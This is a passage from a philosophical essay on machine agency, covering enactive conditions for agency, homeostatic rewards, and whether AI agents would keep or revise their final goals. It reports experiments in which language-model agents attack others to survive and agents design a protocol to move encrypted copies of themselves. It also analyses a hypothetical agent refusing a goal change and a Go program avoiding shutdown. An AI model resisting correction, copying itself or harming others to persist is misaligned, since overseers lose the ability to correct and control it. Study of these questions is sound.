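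Froese and Ziemke (2009) applied these ideas to machines in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They asked how a designer could make features of the world significant from the machine's own perspective, not just the designer's. They thought that, besides a body with sensors and motors, a machine had to maintain its own identity and be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. Many roboticists had hoped that the body would be enough. Froese and Ziemke wanted to explain living minds, and they accepted that an engineer who only wants a useful robot may not need self-maintenance or adaptivity.

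### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned the enactive view into a test with three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

A system is an individual only if it distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. Gas in a container does not qualify, because the container determines where the gas ends. If an observer had to draw the boundary, the observer's own boundary would need explaining too, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation.

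A deployed language model does not meet this condition. Its weights are a file that stays the same whether or not anyone runs it, so it persists without doing anything to maintain itself. Answering questions doesn't repair the servers or generate the electricity it runs on. A popular model earns money that helps pay for both, but this makes the company the self-sustaining system. The model is one of the company's products, like the bread a bakery sells to stay in business.

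Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, at least some of the time. When a mother warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs, but the mother provides the warmth. The system doesn't have to supply the energy itself. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls its flight with slight movements. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in much the same way as someone who falls, but the diver is acting because the diver's own movements caused the descent.

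AI agents come closest to meeting this condition. A coding agent that opens a file, runs a test and chooses what to read next changes its own future input. A person or a timer starts each session, but the condition doesn't require a system to be the active source all the time. On a strict reading the agent still fails, because the activity has to come from an individual.

Normativity requires the standard of success to come from the system itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from their own body, but they aren't actions, because they don't serve any standard of the person's own. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food, and this is a failure for the bacterium because it needs food to survive.

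Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that somebody else has fixed. This rules out ordinary language models, as well as the curious Mario agent, because Pathak and colleagues wrote its reward formula. When a language model gives a wrong answer, it fails by the standards of its user or developer, but the mistake doesn't make it any less able to produce the next answer.

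A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. But Barandiaran and colleagues do not limit agency to living things. They think habits, patterns of brain activity and other processes might also form self-sustaining networks. For example, a habit might survive only if the person keeps practising it. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss a proposal to build artificial agents around such patterns, so that stable ways of moving and sensing would be a basis for the agent's values. A machine could therefore meet the conditions in principle, but it would have to be very different from a file of weights on a server.

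### Rewards that depend on need

Engineers can approximate a living thing's needs much more easily than they can build something that maintains itself. They usually do this with homeostatic rewards, which are based on quantities such as battery charge or body temperature. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) develops a theory of how animals might learn from such needs. In the theory, each quantity has an ideal level, called a set point. The drive $D$ measures how far the animal is from these set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive.

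If the drive is the squared distance from a set point $h^*$, and a meal raises the current level $h$ by $k$, the formulas are:

$$D(h) = (h^* - h)^2, \qquad r = D(h) - D(h+k)$$

Suppose a robot has a set point of 100 and a current level of 60, and each meal adds 20:

| Meal | Change in level | Change in drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 to 80 | 1600 to 400 | 1200 |
| Second | 80 to 100 | 400 to 0 | 400 |
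| Third | 100 to 120 | 0 to 400 | −400 |

The robot has a reason to stop before the third meal, whereas an agent with a fixed reward for food would have a reason to eat it. The robot's reward formula stays the same, but meals lose their value as it fills up, much as the flavoured liquid did for the mice that had drunk their fill.

Keramati and Gutkin's general formula can combine several needs:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

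They recommend choosing $n$ greater than $m$ and $m$ greater than 1. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a single need still gives the rewards in the table. But if the robot is also 40 units short of water, the first meal reduces the drive from about 2263 to 1649, so its reward is only about 613. The researchers wanted thirst to make food less rewarding in this way, because an urgent need should reduce the appeal of things that don't help with it.

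The model also has to give the agent a reason to avoid extreme states on the way to a good one. The three rewards in the table add up to 1200, which is the drop in drive from 1600 at the start to 400 at the end. Any other route from 60 to 120 would give the same total, even if the level fell to 5 on the way. An agent that counted all rewards equally would therefore have no reason to avoid nearly starving, provided it recovered later. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, solves this problem. With discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted total of deviations.

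Such an agent can act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that regularly get a signal before an alcohol injection learn to warm up at the signal. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, the animals' temperature rose above normal when the signal came without the alcohol. A simulated agent that used Keramati and Gutkin's reward learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

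Supporters of the enactive view argue that the robot's need still belongs to its designer, who chose the set point of 100. If the designer changed it to 0, the robot would be rewarded for starving itself and would learn to do so. An animal that wanted to starve would soon die, without anyone having to enforce its need for food. The robot's energy level can also be just a variable in a program, with no effect on whether the program keeps running.

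### Robots with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, want to build machines that have that connection. They observe that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't say whose goals. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a "meta-goal". In Bostrom's argument, an agent protects itself because this helps it achieve some other goal, whereas Man and Damasio's robot would develop its other goals from its need to keep itself intact.

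According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio see feelings as signals that something needs repair. A robot that could sense its own vulnerability should act to reduce threats to its existence. It would need to monitor its internal state, which they think soft robotics and deep learning have made more feasible. For instance, a soft skin full of sensors could register a small cut before it became a large one.

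Such a robot would be easy to damage, so it would have more to lose than a simulated one. To meet the enactive conditions, though, its activity would also have to help maintain the parts that make the activity possible, as an animal's does when it eats and its wounds heal. Most robots don't depend on their own activity in this way. A robot left with a flat battery for a year can start again when somebody charges it, but an animal that has starved to death can't be revived with food.

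### Language models in a survival simulation

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. An agent gained 50 units by reaching a food source, could share energy with other agents or kill them and take theirs, and died if its energy ran out. The researchers explained all these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

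In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Because there was no food, an attack could at best roughly double the time an agent had left.

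The researchers then added a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results table shows a fall from 50% to zero, but the text describes the opposite. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per model, and small differences between models mean little. The results don't support the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

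Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change may show that it had a real survival instinct when it didn't regard the situation as a game. People would probably behave differently in a game too. But both versions were simulations with the same food, energy costs and result of an attack. The change is therefore equally good evidence that GPT-4o's behaviour depended on how the instructions described its situation.

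In another test, the researchers told agents to collect treasure to the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the agents had to cross poison that would soon kill them, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, complied in only a third of the trials. Three others complied every time. The agents that stayed away may have been protecting themselves, but they may also have reasoned that a dead agent can't collect treasure. A test in which the agent was certain to complete the task before dying would separate these explanations better.

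### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more practical reason to keep themselves going. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each agent had memory files, online tools and a harness that woke it regularly. Every call to its model drew on a budget that started at 600 dollars, and the researchers treated running out as death. They assigned no task and organised each agent around its own continued operation.

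Early on, the harness woke an agent called sami every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, so on some nights sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote the file that described its identity and addressed it to the next self to wake up.

Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. At first, almost all messages were reactions to people or to other agents. The default instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and forbade it to pursue self-preservation, resources or power. They also encouraged it to stay silent when it had nothing to respond to.

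In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also merged each agent's separate conversations into one record and changed its labels from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. The researchers think the new instructions probably caused much of the rise, but they can't separate the effects of the several changes they made during the run.

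Even with more activity, none of the agents earned enough to cover its spending, so from 9 May the researchers paid each of them 15 dollars a day. The total number of messages fell, but the share that were spontaneous stayed high. The agents wrote essays, built websites and composed music, and in the twelfth or thirteenth week sami sold a book of its essays for 5 dollars. The group also designed a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent once the others had agreed that its host machine was dead.

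The timing fits poorly with the idea that the threat of death made the agents active. They were mostly reactive while they had a limited budget and the old instructions, and they stayed active after the allowance had removed much of the threat. The harness also contributed to the behavior counted as spontaneous, because it woke the agents, listed things they could do and gave them reflective questions.

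Masumori and colleagues report that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding and solving the problems it must solve to keep running. The agents talked about survival but were less able to secure it. The researchers attribute this partly to the agents' design and partly to phone verification and other online barriers to software.

### A budget described in words

In both experiments, language models were told about death in words. This may simply have prompted them to write about survival, as a writer can describe hunger convincingly without being hungry. In the survival simulation, each agent received a status report listing how many steps it had "survived", along with its parent and descendants, and was asked for its thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that the models learned to reason about survival from human writing. The OpenLife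 agents could also find out that they were part of a research project on artificial life, and some discussed it.

This objection is good evidence that the researchers didn't simply uncover a hidden survival instinct, but it doesn't show that the agents had no motive while they were running. If a line about low energy leads an agent to look for food, postpone other work and change its route when something blocks the way, then the agent treats running out of energy as a reason against some actions. The line helps explain how the agent came to have that motive.

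Researchers could test how closely the behaviour follows the real budget by giving some agents a false warning that their money had nearly run out and letting others run low without any warning. An agent that responded only to words would save money in the first case and carry on as usual in the second. But animals sometimes fail such tests too. A drug can make a well-fed animal eat, and people don't notice carbon monoxide while it poisons them. The more important difference is that a starving animal weakens whether or not it notices, while a model with one cent left computes each word as well as it did with 600 dollars.

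### Whether the material matters

Functionalists think a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. They could therefore reply that money might play the same role for an agent that sugar plays for a bacterium. If an agent's earnings paid for its computing, and it stopped running when the money ran out, then on this view it wouldn't matter that the agent learned its balance by reading a number.

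This reply works against anyone who thinks that only a living body can have a mind. It works less well against Barandiaran and colleagues, who already accept that an agent could be made of something other than living matter. They would object to how OpenLife is organised. The researchers opened the agents' accounts, repaired their faults and paid their bills, so most of the processes that kept the agents running did not depend on what the agents did. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created a self-producing system.

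A functionalist can also deny that motives have to serve survival. Parents run into burning houses to save their children, and hunger strikers refuse food for a political cause. Supporters of the enactive view can answer that people maintain more than their bodies, and that a hunger striker may be protecting an identity or a way of life. This is plausible, but it makes software harder to exclude. An OpenLife agent rewrites the files that shape its behaviour in the next session, and those files may preserve its habits for months. If a person can maintain themselves by protecting a way of life, a sceptic about machines has to explain why an agent can't do the same by preserving its habits in a memory file.

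The enactive account is therefore more convincing about where an organism's goals come from than about which systems can have motives. It explains how something can have a goal that no designer or user gave it, but it gives much less reason to deny that a delivery planner has a motive when a parcel's value determines which way the van goes. Even self-maintenance gives only limited independence. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a long development from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and bacteria are near the beginning. A bacterium pursues food for its own benefit, but it can't ask whether staying alive is worth the effort or decide to care about something else.

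## Whether an autonomous agent would choose its own final goals

A fully autonomous machine could reject its final goal, just as a person can work for a political party for years and then decide that the cause was never worth it. A van-routing program with this ability could conclude that delivering parcels was pointless and take up something else. Totschnig reports that most writers on the long-term future of AI think no rational machine would do this, however intelligent it became.

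### Which goals can go with high intelligence

Their case usually begins with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, for instance by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

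The thesis is supported by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes a bridge is about to collapse will stay off it only if they also want to avoid falling. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about morality without gaining a motive from any of them. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh the motivating beliefs, or it might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

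Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't hopelessly complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who says no intelligent agent could have the final goal of making paperclips must believe that a human society would fail to build an efficient paperclip-maker, even if it badly wanted one and had a million years and enormous resources. They must also believe that the society couldn't pursue paperclips efficiently itself. Armstrong finds this hard to reconcile with human nature, since people will work hard at almost anything for money or under threat.

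He also imagines an oracle, a machine that accurately predicts the consequences of any action people ask about. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent agent that asks which action would produce the most paperclips and then takes that action. Together they would form a highly intelligent system with a trivial goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why the oracle's predictions would fail as soon as the questions were about paperclips.

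These arguments are convincing about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but they give little evidence about which are likely. Armstrong limits his claim to possible agents and doesn't argue that goals and intelligence vary freely while an agent develops. Engineers aim for a small range of goals, and their methods may produce some goals much more easily than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis cautiously, as the claim that making a system very intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. The thesis also leaves open whether an agent will keep the goal it starts with.

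### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to plant trees, and an engineer offers to replace it with the goal of painting fences. The agent predicts what would happen in each case:

| Choice | Trees planted | Fences painted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accept the new goal | 10 | 5,000 |

The agent's only standard for comparing the two futures is the number of trees, so keeping its goal scores 1,000 and accepting the new one scores 10. It may correctly predict that it would be content with 5,000 fences after the change, but this doesn't affect its decision because it doesn't care about fences yet. It therefore refuses the offer, and would refuse any other new goal that led to fewer trees.

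Totschnig calls this the finality argument. In another version, only a higher goal could give an agent a reason to change its final goal, and by definition no goal is higher. Bostrom thinks a software agent may care even more about keeping its final goal than about surviving. The tree-planter could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on, but if it survived and its goal changed to painting fences, few trees would get planted.

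*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. An agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This is a reasonable point about irrationality, but it doesn't change the numbers in the table. An agent that chooses whichever future contains more trees will still turn the offer down, whether or not accepting would be irrational. As with self-preservation, the argument for refusing applies only to an agent that looks ahead. An agent that cared only about the trees it planted today would not object to having its goal changed tonight.

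Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would change its own final goal:

- **Making deals.** A landowner might lend land only to agents that value keeping promises for its own sake. The tree-planter could adopt that value and let the landowner verify it.
- **Other people's preferences.** A sponsor might simply want the agent to have a different goal and pay well for the change.
- **Goals about goals.** An agent might want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
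- **Storage costs.** An agent that will never leave Norway might delete the part of its goal that deals with palm trees.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend the idea of deals in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They argue that if agents can partly observe each other's utility functions, the rules by which they assign values to outcomes, each has a reason to adopt one that makes others treat it well. In highly competitive environments, the agents might all end up with nearly the same utility function. They consider this a problem only for a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. A weaker version holds only that each combination is possible in at least one environment.

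In all of these cases, the agent changes its goals because the change serves a goal it already has. The tree-planter comes to value promises because doing so gets it more land for trees, and it still values trees afterward. Bostrom gives the human example of someone who doesn't particularly like children now but chooses to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. That person will gain a new final goal, but they probably already wanted to be a parent or to have the experiences that come with it.

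Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that real agents make mistakes. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so an agent might unknowingly take an action that changes its goal. Many programs also don't look for the best possible action and may settle for one that is good enough, because calculating the best would take too long. A tree-planter that accepted any plan with at least ten trees could knowingly take the engineer's offer. The finality argument is therefore weaker for the agents people can build than for perfect planners. But an agent that loses its goal by accident, or because it accepts plans that are good enough, hasn't found anything wrong with the goal.

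### Totschnig on what a goal means

Totschnig thinks an agent could find something wrong with its goal. He considers two familiar objections to the finality argument and admits that both are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate aims. Defenders of the argument reply that the human mind is a muddle of instincts and social influences, so these people never had a single final goal to change. The second is that the ability to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. They reply that it may be a mark only of human intelligence.

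He himself objects to the idea that what an agent ultimately wants is separate from what it believes about the world. He rejects two assumptions that follow from this idea: that a goal keeps the same meaning while the agent learns, and that the agent's growing understanding has no effect on whether it considers the goal valid.

Totschnig borrows a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen to show how meaning can change. If a machine has used up all the paper and all the people to make paperclips, are the objects it made still paperclips? They have the right shape, but nobody could clip anything with them. A machine that decided they weren't paperclips would have a reason to leave the paper and the people alone.

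Petersen suggested that designers might avoid the problem by specifying the exact alloy, shape and size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. Even the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second. He compares the machine to a modern person whose instructions mention phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning objects released. That person could conclude that the task is impossible because phlogiston doesn't exist, or could try to work out what the writer would have wanted had the writer known modern chemistry. Lawyers have a similar dispute about how to interpret old constitutions.

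### Goals whose concepts break down

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats this as a technical problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. If a programmer defines a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmer defined by the movement of atoms in classical physics. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

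The programmer could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since these don't depend on any theory of physics. But the agent might then warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and sensor readings only stand in for those effects.

He proposes translating the old goal into the new model, and tests the idea on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

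De Blanc's program looks for the translation that lets each model predict the other as accurately as possible. The value of a place $s$ in the new model is then:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

$P(t \mid s)$ is the probability that the translation assigns to the old place $t$ when the agent is at the new place $s$. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent goes to that end, as most people would expect.

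The result is less obvious for other goals. If the original goal were to stand in the third place from the left, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the fourth place and only about 0.5 to the third. The agent would stand one step from the right-hand end, although its designer may have cared about the distance from the left. The translation preserves the structure of the old model, which doesn't contain the designer's reasons. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

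Totschnig argues that a learning agent that reinterprets its goal in effect decides its goal, and so is fully autonomous for all practical purposes. Nobody can predict how a machine with a very unfamiliar view of the world would understand an instruction to serve humanity. He is right that this unpredictability could defeat a designer's attempt at control, but interpreting a goal unpredictably is different from choosing a final goal. The agent in the corridor does not evaluate whether standing at the right-hand end is worthwhile. When its goal no longer fits its model, a procedure that de Blanc wrote revises the goal to fit.

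A more sophisticated agent might try to work out what its designers would have wanted, but only if it already wanted to do what they intended. If it decided that its goal was meaningless, any replacement would have to come from its other motives. An agent with no other motives would have no basis for choosing a new goal and might stop acting.

### Whether a goal is worth pursuing

Totschnig relies more heavily on his argument about validity. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal is valid because of some value it is supposed to further. People make paperclips to keep papers together, for instance, and making more than anyone could use serves no purpose. Totschnig concludes that a general AI wouldn't pursue just any goal people gave it, but would adopt one that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

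Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in whichever source is the right one. A self-driving car can't discover values this way, because it can learn only about road traffic.

The weak point is the step from knowing that a goal is unjustified to giving it up. Like the system that knew its owner didn't want the town flooded, a machine could know that its goal has no justification and still pursue it, unless it already cared about having justified goals. Totschnig thinks a general intelligence would treat an unjustified goal as irrelevant. But if every goal needs a value to support it, that value presumably needs support too. Unless this chain goes on forever, it ends either with something the agent cares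 about for no further reason or with a reason that can motivate the agent by itself.

Dennis describes an agent that has the goal of making paperclips and a higher utility function that measures the good of humanity. When people have enough paperclips, the higher function selects something else for the agent to make. The agent gives up its goal because that goal no longer serves its values, much as Totschnig describes, but it can't give up the higher function. Dennis suspects that Totschnig would deny it full autonomy for this reason, but she isn't sure he would be right, and many people who watched such an agent would say that it made up its own mind.

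Totschnig accuses his opponents of assuming that future AI will resemble today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), responding to him on Uppsala University's *Ethics Blog*, questions the opposite habit of projecting a human self-image onto future AI. An agent that examines the source of its values before deciding what to do resembles a philosopher more than any existing program. Such an agent may still be possible, but its designers or its training would have to give it an interest in where its values come from.

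### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who expect a superintelligent machine to keep a foolish goal use the word "intelligence" in two ways. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find means to a given goal, like a foot soldier working out how to carry out an order. General intelligence also includes the ability to step back from a task and consider what matters, like an army's commander deciding to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence would also enable it to reflect on its goals.

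Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Those who fear such machines suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Yet they also suppose that it would never think that an honest win is more honourable, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary. A program that can think about its electricity supply is already thinking about things outside the game, so they ask why it wouldn't also question the importance of winning.

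In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a machine being able to think any thought. A superintelligent machine might write excellent papers on ethics and be able to reconsider its goals, but have no motive to change them. A Go program, for example, could understand why people admire honest players. It would act on the thought that it needs electricity, because losing power would stop it from winning, but thoughts about honour have no such connection to its goal.

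Müller and Cannon's own examples fit this answer. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and an adult lets a child win at chess because the game is supposed to be fun for both of them. In each case, stepping back from the immediate task reveals another aim the person already had.

### Reason as a source of motives

Followers of Kant deny that every change of goal must start from an existing desire. Müller and Cannon describe Kant as holding that more rational beings both understand morality better and are more motivated to act on it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) attributes to Parfit and Peter Singer the related hope that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to real moral insight. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show how reason could do this, arguing that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act at all, so it must claim a right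 to them. To be consistent, it must then recognise the same right in all other agents.

An agent could avoid Gewirth's conclusion by never claiming a right. The tree-planter needs freedom of movement to plant trees, but it can try to get that freedom without believing that it or anyone else is owed it. Even if its beliefs contradicted each other, it would need a reason to care. Bostrom notes that inconsistent beliefs can make an agent lose a series of bets, but that an agent that never expects to gamble has little reason to worry about this.

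Dung examines another argument that a superintelligent machine would have to be moral. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that an intelligent being can discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Philosophers call the last assumption moral internalism. If all three are true, a superintelligent machine would know what is right and therefore be motivated to do it.

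These views are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% opposed it. The figures don't show how many specialists held both views, and Dung thinks people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists.

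Dung doesn't dispute any of the three views. He argues that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about how intelligent beings will behave. Internalists know that a professor of ethics might have no interest in behaving well. They say that such a person doesn't sincerely make moral judgments, perhaps because the professor uses words like "ought" only to report what others think. Internalists could say the same about a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, though Dung remarks that this isn't comforting.

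This defeats the argument from internalism, but a Kantian could make the bolder claim that no agent can become very intelligent without also coming to care about moral reasons. Dung discusses a suggestion of this kind by the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. More broadly, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that effective intelligence requires an agent to focus on what is relevant, which depends on what was associated with value in the past. If so, a highly intelligent agent would need some values to begin with, but they needn't be moral, and the agent wouldn't have chosen them.

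Dung's evidence against a close connection comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a program to be very good at earning almost any reward, including foolish ones. Some game-playing programs learned to circle indefinitely because this earned points, and becoming more skilful didn't make them stop. But such programs have almost no information about anything outside their game, and a trained network doesn't always end up pursuing the reward used to train it. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce a system that handles complex real-world tasks.

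### People who override biological aims

Human beings may be the best evidence that an intelligent agent can reject its original goals. People evolved strong desires for food, sex and survival, yet monks take vows of celibacy and soldiers volunteer for missions they don't expect to survive. Müller and Cannon stress that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

A follower of Hume would say that a monk gives up sex because he loves God, wants peace of mind or fears damnation. A Kantian would say that recognising a duty may have been enough to move him. His behaviour is the same in either case, so it can't show who is right. His own account may not show this either, because people often misjudge their motives.

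Dung suggests that humans may not revise their final goals at all, if these are basic drives such as the need for food and oxygen. A monk who fasts, for example, still gets hungry but acts on a stronger motive. The suggestion doesn't fit people who give up a political cause they had learned to value for its own sake, though even they usually have an earlier motive for leaving. Someone who quits a party after learning that its leaders tortured prisoners probably already objected to cruelty.

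Unlike the tree-planter, people seem to have many motives and no fixed scale for weighing them, so a new fact or a good argument can strengthen one motive relative to another. The tree-planter has only one standard, and nothing it learns about cruelty or beauty can count against planting trees. Giving it a second goal wouldn't remove this difference if a fixed formula combined the two goals, because it would judge any change to the formula by the formula it already had.

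Designers could build an agent whose motives compete as people's do, or one with a standing desire to have goals it can justify. Such an agent might reject the task its designers gave it, though its motives for doing so would still come from its design and training, much as people's come from their genes and upbringing. A reasonable standard for autonomy is that an agent can give up any particular final goal when enough of its other motives count against it. A machine with many loosely ordered motives could meet that standard, unlike one that reliably maximised a single fixed score. Requiring an agent to choose its final goals without relying on any earlier motive would be less reasonable, because probably no human could do so either, and such a choice would be hard to distinguish from a random one.

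## How a system without human drives would differ, and whether language models are such systems

People can reject a goal partly because they have so many other motives. Someone staying late to finish a report may also be hungry, dread the drive home and wonder whether the boss will notice. Most of these motives come from evolution. Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent alien had similar ones, because it too would have evolved. It might care about food and injury, and a member of a social species might also resent free-riders. But he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

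People who expect machines to be ambitious or resentful mistakenly assume that machines have human drives. Bostrom illustrates this mistake with Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably never considered whether a giant bug would find a woman attractive. It is also a mistake to assume that a machine without human drives would be calm and therefore harmless.

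### What each missing drive would change

Hunger returns several times a day, however good the last meal was, so it keeps giving people new goals. A system with nothing like it could finish a task and have no reason to start another. It would also have no reason to take a break. A digging machine, for example, would not stop for lunch as a hungry labourer does, but would carry on until it finished the trench or its battery ran out. It would recharge before then only if it could predict that a flat battery would stop the digging.

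Fear protects people from dangers they haven't thought through. A hiker jumps back from a stick that looks like a snake before working out what it is. A machine without fear would avoid only damage that it could predict and that mattered to its goal. It might handle unfamiliar dangers worse than a frightened person would, but it wouldn't panic, and a threat would affect it only if its goal was at risk.

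Boredom makes people drop activities that lead nowhere. Bostrom's imaginary agent that counts its 32 paperclips forever doesn't get bored. A human clerk would stop after a few counts, even if another count would make a mistake slightly less likely. The same lack of boredom would make a machine excellent at keeping watch overnight.

A machine that didn't care about status wouldn't boast or hide a mistake to save face. It also wouldn't feel the shame that stops many people from doing things no law forbids. It might still protect its reputation if its customers' trust helped it achieve a goal, but only while it thought customers might find out what it was doing.

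The lack of concern for others would probably matter most. A machine without that concern would have no reason to spare a person who was in its way, but it would also have no reason to hurt anyone who wasn't, because spite requires caring what happens to someone.

The behavior of a system without these drives would depend on what other motives it has. If it has none, it has no reason to act, though it might still run reflexes and fixed routines, as a thermostat does. If its only motive is to get a high reward signal, it might tamper with the signal. If it has a single goal in the outside world, it might pursue that goal without the competing motives that restrain people.

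### The dark room

Some neuroscientists think the brain's basic aim is to avoid surprise, meaning improbable sensations. An animal with no other aim should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates why animals don't do this.

Karl Friston, who developed the theory, answers that surprise depends on what an animal expects. If $m$ is the animal's model of the world, its surprise at a sensation $s$ is $-\log_2 p(s \mid m)$. Suppose an animal expects to see seven kinds of lively scene, each with a probability of 0.14, and darkness with a probability of 0.02:

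$$-\log_2 0.14 \approx 2.84 \text{ bits}, \qquad -\log_2 0.02 \approx 5.64 \text{ bits}$$

The animal leaves the dark room, even though the view there never changes, because each look around surprises it about twice as much as it would outside. Friston points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves, and these animals stay in the dark because they expect it.

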